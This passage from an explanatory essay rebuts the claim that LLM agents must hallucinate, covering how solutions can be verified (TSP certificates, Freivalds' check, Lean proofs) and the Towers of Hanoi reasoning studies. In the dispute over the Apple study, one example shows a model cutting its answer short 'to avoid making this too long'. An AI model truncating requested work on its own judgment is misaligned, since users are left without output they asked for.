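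The Sikkas' limit of N²·d operations fails for A₂ as it does for A₁, since A₂ can also write more than one token and call tools. Their separate claim about how much computation checking takes would, if true, affect people and ordinary programs as well as LLMs. That claim is false in general, but checking does seem to be hard in their main example, where A₂ has to confirm that a travelling salesperson's route is the shortest.

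### Short routes and shortest routes

The salesperson must visit n cities once each and return to the start, and A₂ has the distance between every two cities. The Sikkas say that A₂ must compare the claimed route with all (n − 1)!/2 possible routes if it works "without leveraging precomputed bounds, heuristics, or other approximations". For 20 cities, there are 19! ways to order the cities after the first, and each route appears twice because the salesperson can travel it in either direction. That leaves about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, which the Sikkas round up to 10¹⁷. A computer that compared a billion routes per second would take almost two years.

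Checking that a given route is valid and at most, say, 900 km long is much easier. The checker ticks off the cities and adds up 20 distances. The question "Is there a route of at most 900 km?" is therefore in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions where every yes answer has a certificate, which is evidence that a polynomial-time program can check. Here the certificate is the route.

The class coNP consists of the problems for which every "no" answer has a certificate. "Is this route the shortest?" is in coNP because a shorter route proves that the answer is "no". Nobody knows of a kind of certificate for "yes" answers that is always short enough to check in polynomial time.

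Papadimitriou and Steiglitz proved in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (1977) that recognising a route that isn't the shortest is NP-complete. Confirming that a route is the shortest is therefore coNP-complete, and no polynomial-time program can do it for every set of distances unless P = NP.

Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a network contains a loop that visits every point once. They show that this problem remains NP-complete even when given a path that visits every point once but whose ends aren't linked. They then set the distance between two points to 1 if they are linked and 2 if they aren't. With 20 points, joining the ends of the path gives a route of length 19 + 2 = 21. A shorter route would have length 20 and use only links, so it would be the loop. A program that can tell whether the route of length 21 is the shortest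 can therefore tell whether the loop exists. *Minimal TSP Tour is coNP-Complete* (De Biasi, 2014) gives another proof, starting from 3-SAT.

The Sikkas chose a problem that theorists believe is hard. But nobody has proved the Sikkas' claim that checking a solution can take exponential time. Theorists could once use the exponential-time hypothesis to derive an exponential lower bound for finding the shortest route, but OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in autumn 2026.

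A user may also accept a weaker guarantee. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz show that checking whether a route is within any fixed percentage of the shortest is just as hard if the distances can be arbitrary. On ordinary maps, however, a detour is never shorter than the direct way, and they mention a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest. If this algorithm returns a route of 900 km, every route must be at least 600 km long. A checker can therefore confirm that an agent's route of 620 km is at most about 3% longer than the shortest.

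### Why brute force is unnecessary

In 1962 Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a method for finding the shortest route that is much faster than comparing every route. Suppose the path home–A–B–C is longer than home–B–A–C. Then no shortest route begins home–A–B–C, because swapping A and B would shorten it. The Held–Karp method stores only the shorter path, which eliminates every route that begins with the longer one.

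For every set of cities and every city in the set, the method stores the length of the shortest path that starts at home, visits the whole set and ends at that city. It begins with small sets. To fill in an entry for a larger set, it tries each possible second-to-last city, adds the distance from there to the last city to an entry it has already stored, and keeps the smallest total.

For 20 cities, the table has about 5 million entries, and filling it takes about 45 million additions. The usual estimate, n²·2ⁿ, is higher, at about 4 × 10⁸ operations, but the number of routes is still more than 100 million times larger than that. A laptop can run the method in about a second. The method also meets the Sikkas' condition, since it uses no precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations.

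The 20-city problem even falls within the Sikkas' threshold. A prompt with a full table of distances has at least 400 tokens, so with d = 3,072, N²·d is at least 492 million. But the threshold doesn't account for depth, so falling within it doesn't mean that an LLM could solve the problem in one pass. A chain of thought with one token per addition would fill 350 answers of maximum length and cost about $1,800 at the price of Claude Fable 5.2. An agent would do much better to run the method as code.

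Newspapers have made the same mistake as the Sikkas. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a Washington Post claim that a laptop would take 1,000 years to find the most efficient route between 22 cities. The Held–Karp method needs about 220 million additions to find that route.

Papadimitriou and Steiglitz pointed out in 1977 that the number of candidates is not a lower bound on the time needed to find the best one. In their counterexample, a machine is free for 50 hours, one job would take all 50, and 100 other jobs would take an hour each. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 of the short jobs, but a program only has to pick the 50 that pay best and compare their total with the pay for the long job.

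The Held–Karp method becomes impractical as the number of cities grows. Each additional city more than doubles the work, and 50 cities would take an estimated 3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

### Proving that a route is the shortest

Researchers have nevertheless proved that some routes through tens of thousands of cities are the shortest possible. They do this by finding a lower bound on the length of every possible route. If a route's length equals that bound, no other route can be shorter.

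For example, suppose four towns lie at the corners of a rectangle 2 km wide and 100 km long. The route around the edge is 204 km. If we assign the number 1 to each town, the numbers for any two towns add up to 2, which is no more than the distance between them in km. A route has two links at every town, so adding the numbers at the ends of all its links counts each town's number twice. Every route is therefore at least 2 × 4 = 8 km long.

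This bound is poor because it leaves out the long gap between the two ends of the rectangle. A route must cross the gap at least twice. The towns' own numbers account for 2 km of each crossing, which leaves at least 98 km. Adding 2 × 98 = 196 raises the bound to 204 km, which is the length of the route around the edge, so no route is shorter. Anyone can check this argument without listing the other routes.

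| Claim about a 20-city route | How the checker confirms it | Work |
|---|---|---|
| It is valid and at most 900 km long | Adding up its distances | About 20 additions |
| No route is shorter | Comparing all routes | 6 × 10¹⁶ routes |
| No route is shorter | Held–Karp method | 45 million additions |
| No route is shorter | Checking a lower bound that the solver supplies | A few hundred additions, if one number per city is enough |

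Larger problems need more elaborate rules, which researchers find with linear programming, a standard method for optimising a quantity under linear constraints. If the bound is still too low, they split the possible routes into two groups, such as those that use a certain road and those that don't, and find a bound for each. They may have to split these groups many times.

Applegate, Bixby and colleagues published a certificate of this kind in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (2009). It is a 32.2-megabyte file containing a route of length 142,382,641, 18,312 rules that every route must obey, and the numbers needed to derive lower bounds on route length. The rules alone give a lower bound about 963 units below the length of the route in the file. The file then splits the possible routes into groups and gives a lower bound above 142,382,640 for each group. Since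 all the distances are whole numbers, no route can be shorter than the one in the file.

Finding the solution took more than 136 years of processor time. A program of 6,646 lines checked the certificate in 569 hours, about 2,000 times less. It spent nearly all of this time confirming 826 unusual rules, and everything else took under half an hour. Applegate and colleagues could have reduced the time by including proofs of more rules in the certificate, but that would have made it much larger.

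They also describe the first such proof, from 1954, in which George Dantzig and two colleagues found the shortest route through 49 US cities. There are about 6 × 10⁶⁰ routes through 49 cities, but the proof is short enough to check by hand.

The Sikkas exclude these methods by ruling out precomputed bounds. But a bound like this is a proof rather than an approximation, and A₁ could send it to A₂ with the route.

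The Sikkas are right that confirming an answer can be harder than finding it. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun found the shortest route between the 81,998 Korean bars about a day after receiving the distances, but his colleagues needed roughly two more months to prove it was the shortest. The whole computation took about 44 years of processor time.

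Proof length also varies greatly between problems. The Korean proof splits the routes into 2,121 subproblems, while an earlier one for 49,603 historic sites in the United States has 830,505. The researchers changed their strategy to reduce the number, but they don't know whether they were also lucky.

### Checking a matrix product

Matrix multiplication, another of the Sikkas' examples, is a counterexample to their claim that checking a solution takes at least as long as finding one. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a random check that an agent can use to test its matrix program's output. To test whether C is the product of A and B, a program picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares C·r with A·(B·r).

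Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but an agent's answer, C, has 51 as the last entry. If r = (0, 1), then C·r is (22, 51), while B·r is (6, 8) and A·(B·r) is (22, 50). The results differ, so C is wrong. The list (1, 1) also reveals the error, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) don't, because they multiply the wrong entry by zero.

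The same argument works for matrices of any size. If C is wrong, it has a wrong entry in some row and some column j. With the other entries of r fixed, changing the j-th from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in that row. The difference can't be zero in both cases, so the two results differ for at least half of all lists.

Each check takes about 3n² multiplications, according to *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017). Twenty checks reduce the risk of missing an error to about one in a million. For n = 1,000, they take 6 × 10⁷ multiplications, compared with 10⁹ for the schoolbook method.

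A program can get the same reliability from one check if it picks the entries of r from a million whole numbers instead of from 0 and 1, because at most one of the million values for the j-th entry would make the check miss the error. This reduces the work to 3 million multiplications. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes a version that picks only one random number x and uses x, x², x³ and so on as the entries of r.

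The list has to be random. If it were all ones, the check would compare row sums, and it would miss an entry that was 5 too large if another in the same row was 5 too small. *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018) reports that nobody had found an equally fast check that is always right and uses no randomness.

OpenAI's recent lower bound shows that multiplying two n × n matrices using only ordinary arithmetic takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. Once n is larger than 1,296, that is more than the 3n² multiplications a random check takes. Until this result, the Sikkas could have objected that a faster way to multiply matrices might take as little work as checking.

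Checking can even help repair the answer. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) describes a randomised algorithm that can correct a matrix product in little more than n² steps if only a few entries are wrong.

But *Maverick* (2026), which concerns checking a language model's computations when someone else runs them, points out that Freivalds's test saves no work when a matrix is multiplied by a single list of numbers. Computing that product directly already takes only about n² operations.

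### Proofs that a small program can check

A developer can also require an agent to supply a proof that a computer can check, written in a programming language such as Lean. Lean's kernel, a comparatively small program, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier results. The kernel doesn't have to find the steps, so it can check proofs that would be extremely hard to discover.

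Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced such a proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and the theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which translated the proof into Lean in 24 days. The translation has about 43.1 million lines, almost 2,900 for each page of the original. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every logical step.

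In the Sikkas' terms, the agents are A₁ and the kernel is A₂, which doesn't have to be an LLM. It doesn't matter how often the agents hallucinated, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow. The work also uncovered mistakes in the published proof. Most were minor, but Axiom lists 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which Cureton and colleagues used a different argument.

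The kernel can't determine whether the theorem in the file is the one people wanted proved. If an agent had defined "simple group" incorrectly, the kernel would have accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement. Someone still has to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on, but this is far less work than reading 43.1 million lines.

The same approach applies to software, which the Sikkas consider an especially important case. They point out that the number of states a program can be in grows exponentially with its number of components, so a checker can't examine them all, but often it doesn't have to. For example, a system of 100 switches has about 10³⁰ states. If all the switches start off and every operation flips exactly two of them, the number of switches that are on is always even. A checker can confirm this from the starting state and each kind of operation, without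 examining every state. Finding a suitable argument for a large program can be very difficult, but the solver does that, not the checker.

### Answers without a certificate

Unless NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt, some shortest routes have no certificate that a polynomial-time program can check. Proofs that these routes are shortest do exist, such as a list of all the other routes, but they are too long to be useful.

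People and ordinary programs also have this difficulty when confirming that a route is the shortest, and an LLM agent can use the same software they do. For a problem with 2,141 stops in the Korean city of Daejeon, the University of Waterloo team could run its solver, Concorde, with the default settings and wait for the answer, and an agent could do the same. For the largest problems, the researchers had to adjust the method as they went along.

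For any reliable proof checker, some true statements have no proof that it would accept. If a program eventually stops, a record of its run proves that it does. But some programs run forever and have no proof of this that the checker would accept. Otherwise a computer could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching through all possible proofs that it never stops.

Many everyday tasks lack certificates for a different reason. The Sikkas' examples of work for agents include booking travel and filing taxes. A program can check that a booking's dates match the request and that the figures on a tax form add up, but no mathematical proof can establish that the hotel has reserved the room or that the customer has declared all her income. A checker has to get that information from the hotel, the bank or the customer. This difficulty doesn't depend on the number of operations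 in a forward pass.

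## Towers of Hanoi: what models did when tested

Sikka and Sikka support their view of reasoning models with one experiment, a study by researchers at Apple. They say it shows a "reasoning collapse" on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that "inherently requires an exponential time computation". The models did fail, but on fairly small versions of the puzzle, far below the Sikkas' threshold. Later experiments suggest that the main cause was errors building up over many easy steps.

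### An exponential number of easy moves

The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start on the left peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move them all to the right peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

Before the largest disk can move to the right peg, the other n − 1 disks have to be on the middle peg. Afterwards they have to move on top of it. If n − 1 disks take T moves, n disks therefore take 2T + 1. One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n take 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

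No method can use fewer moves, so the Sikkas are right that writing out the solution takes exponential time. But each move is easy to find. On every odd-numbered move, the player moves the smallest disk. If n is even, it goes one peg to the right (or from the right peg back to the left one), and if n is odd, it goes the other way. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

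A solver can even work out a move without knowing the earlier ones. In binary, the position of the last 1 in the move's number gives the disk. For example, 500 is 111110100, where the last 1 is third from the right, so move 500 moves the third-smallest disk. That disk always goes round the pegs in the same direction, and this is its 63rd move, so in a ten-disk puzzle it goes from the right peg to the left. This calculation is in TC0. Like the list of all strings, the puzzle therefore takes a lot of computation because the answer is long.

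### Apple's experiment

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase gradually.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checkers Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for n = 3 |
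| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to n |

The tests compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. They also included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, without tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the attempt a failure. Solutions didn't have to be the shortest possible.

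On Towers of Hanoi, Claude with extended thinking was almost perfect with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and in none with nine. Across the four puzzles, reasoning gave no advantage at the smallest sizes, helped at medium ones, and made no difference at the largest, where every model failed.

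Two other results surprised Shojaee and colleagues. The models' chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter near the point of collapse, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included an algorithm for solving Towers of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping, the models still failed at about the same sizes as before.

Solution length didn't predict which puzzles were hard. Models solved more than half of the Towers of Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves, but failed at River Crossing puzzles that take 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles for models to learn from.

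The Sikkas' argument doesn't predict these results either. For a 400-token prompt, as in the 20-city example, their threshold is about 492 million operations, which is more than the number of moves needed for 28 disks. The models failed at eight disks, which need 255 moves. Theorem 1 as worded sets no minimum size, and the number of moves grows faster than n³, so the theorem implies that a model must hallucinate even with five disks, which Claude solved almost every time.

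### The dispute over the results

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. His main objection was that the experiment treated a failure to write out every move as a failure to reason. One move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. Models also sometimes stopped before reaching the limit, and one output gave the reason as "to avoid making this too long".

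Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat that holds k people can take n pairs across only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues had used a three-person boat for puzzles with six or more pairs, and counted every answer to those puzzles as a failure. Their Blocks World prompt asked for the fewest moves, which is NP-hard to find, although the simulator accepted any valid solution.

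Lawsen asked several models for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy with under 5,000 tokens per answer, but admits that he ran too few trials to draw a firm statistical conclusion.

The programmer Simon Willison likewise saw the puzzles as trick questions, which become so long that models run out of tokens. A token shortage can explain failures at 13 disks, but not at eight, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen notes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models misjudge how much they can write. Such a misjudgment would explain why some stop early, but not why they make illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues report in a revised version of their paper that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language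 Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Towers of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, so a shortage of tokens wasn't the main cause of failure there.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted some of the criticism. They dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs. They rejected the test that asked models for a program, because the standard code is probably in the training data and reproducing it reveals little about reasoning. This is a fair point about what the models understand, but it doesn't support the Sikkas' claim. Their theorem includes agents, and an agent can run the program and get all 32,767 moves.

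### How small errors add up

A model that can work out every move can still fail the puzzle if it makes occasional errors. If each move is right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance of getting all s moves right is p^s. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would complete the 1,023 moves for ten disks about 36% of the time.

| Accuracy per move | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 20 disks (1,048,575 moves) |
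|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 77% | 36% | Practically zero |
| 99.9999% | 99.97% | 99.9% | 35% |

This simple model can produce an apparent collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved the puzzle with eight disks 18.2% of the time, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At the same accuracy, it would solve nine disks only about 3% of the time and would have an over 40% chance of failing 25 times in a row. The drop to zero therefore doesn't show that R1 got worse at making moves when the puzzle grew.

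Shojaee and colleagues note that models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10, and take this as a sign of inconsistent reasoning. But individual runs would vary this much by chance even if the error rate were constant. At 1% per move, about 39% of runs contain an error in the first 50 moves, and 37% get through the first 100 without one.

Errors aren't really independent, however. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. One task was to write the first c moves for ten disks. Raju and Netrapalli numbered the disks in random order, so that the models couldn't recite a memorised solution, and gave the models the rule about the last 1 in binary. Accuracy still collapsed as c increased.

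They report that the formula for independent errors fits their data badly. In their alternative, attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, the resulting errors accumulate over the text, and the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate r, and q, roughly the number of directions in which an error can push the result. For q = 2 it simplifies to

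accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²)).

For example, if r is 1/40,000, accuracy is 98% for 100 moves, 63% for 200 and 22% for 400. If errors were independent and accuracy for 200 moves were also 63%, accuracy would fall much more gently, from 80% for 100 moves to 40% for 400.

The formula fitted the results for Towers of Hanoi and most of the other tasks, but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked again when the prompt made the model follow one fixed algorithm, which suggests that the model had been switching methods. A good fit with two adjustable parameters doesn't prove that attention noise is the cause, but there is some further evidence for it. When a prompt told Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each digit with its place in the number, its multiplication became more accurate than that of the stronger Pro model with an ordinary prompt. Labels would not have helped if the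 task had been beyond what the network can compute.

Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable token. It still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine, so random choices between tokens weren't the main cause. This is consistent with Raju and Netrapalli's explanation, since errors in attention occur even when tokens aren't chosen randomly.

The other assumption is that nobody repairs errors. Whether that holds depends on the puzzle and on the software around the model. In Towers of Hanoi, a player can reach the goal from any legal position, so a model that notices a wrong but legal move can still solve the puzzle, though it takes longer. In Checkers Jumping, pieces can't move backwards, so one wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

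### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly using gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode.

MAKER calls the model separately for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so the model never has to read a long history of earlier moves. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. Software discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format. It collects replies until one answer has appeared three more times than any other, then passes the resulting position to the next call.

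Suppose that a reply is right with probability p, all wrong replies agree with one another, and an answer needs a lead of k votes. The chance of getting all s moves right is then

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

If each vote is right with probability p = 99.9%, the chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle without an error is practically zero when a move needs a lead of k = 1 vote to win, 35% for k = 2 and 99.9% for k = 3. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per move.

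Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two trial runs on 10,000 random positions, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same position wrong twice. In the full run, a few positions were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of votes. Discarding long or badly formatted replies helped reduce repeated mistakes. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. When Meyerson and colleagues included the discarded replies in their analysis, they found many more positions where the first two votes were both wrong.

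MAKER is a direct counterexample to Theorem 1 because it is an LLM-based agent that made no mistakes on a task that takes exponentially many steps. Unlike an agent that runs a Lua program, it had no tool that worked out the moves. The Sikkas could fairly object that people supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution rather than insight, and that some important tasks may not divide into such easy steps.

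### When voting fails

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested the same idea on Checkers Jumping as well as Towers of Hanoi, using o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and two Chinese reasoning models. They again supplied the strategy and allowed no tools. On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move, low enough for voting to work.

Checkers Jumping takes far fewer moves than Towers of Hanoi, but a few of them were much harder than the rest. With 12 or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini got some moves wrong more than half the time, and GPT-5.2 did so with 15. Taking more votes on those moves makes the result worse. If each vote has a 40% chance of going to the right answer and otherwise goes to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins 23% of the time when it needs a lead of three votes, and under 2% of the time when it needs a lead of ten.

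In a long row of identical letters, o4-mini tended to leave out a red checker and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Positions in Towers of Hanoi are easier to copy because every disk has its own number. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) likewise treats solution length as only one of three properties that limit how well a model can learn a puzzle, along with how many moves are possible and how local their effects are.

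Different models struggled with different positions, so these errors don't point to a limit that all transformers share. Pushkin and Abbé reduced the errors by giving the model slightly more context. Their system, LEAD, first asks the model for several independent predictions of the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and the one before. The system discards predictions that contradict the moves already made and takes a vote among the rest. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, which take 195 moves. GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17 of each, which take 323, but each solution took about 43.5 million tokens.

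These four models are older than the leading models of December 2026, and GPT-5.2 ran at low reasoning effort, so the results don't show where current models would fail.

### Longer and more realistic tasks

Agents also do worse on long tasks that are closer to real work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) has 46 long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal, and it gives credit for partial progress. In July 2026 the best model, Grok 4.5, earned at least 95% of the credit on 13 tasks (28.3%). It averaged 51% over all the tasks, so it often got part of the way. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) extended the benchmark to 77 tasks in October, and attributes the difficulty to sustaining productive work and preserving progress as well as to individual reasoning steps.

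The software around a model affects how quickly its performance declines as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes in which each stage must trigger the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-stage sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones. When the same model worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, its score declined much less.

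The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

If Fable 5.2 is a transformer like its predecessors, this rise means about two-fifths of the earlier failures didn't come from a limit all transformers share. The index can't show what caused the remaining failures. Nobody has worked out how many operations each project requires, and an agent that misreads its instructions gets the same mark as one whose task is too complex.
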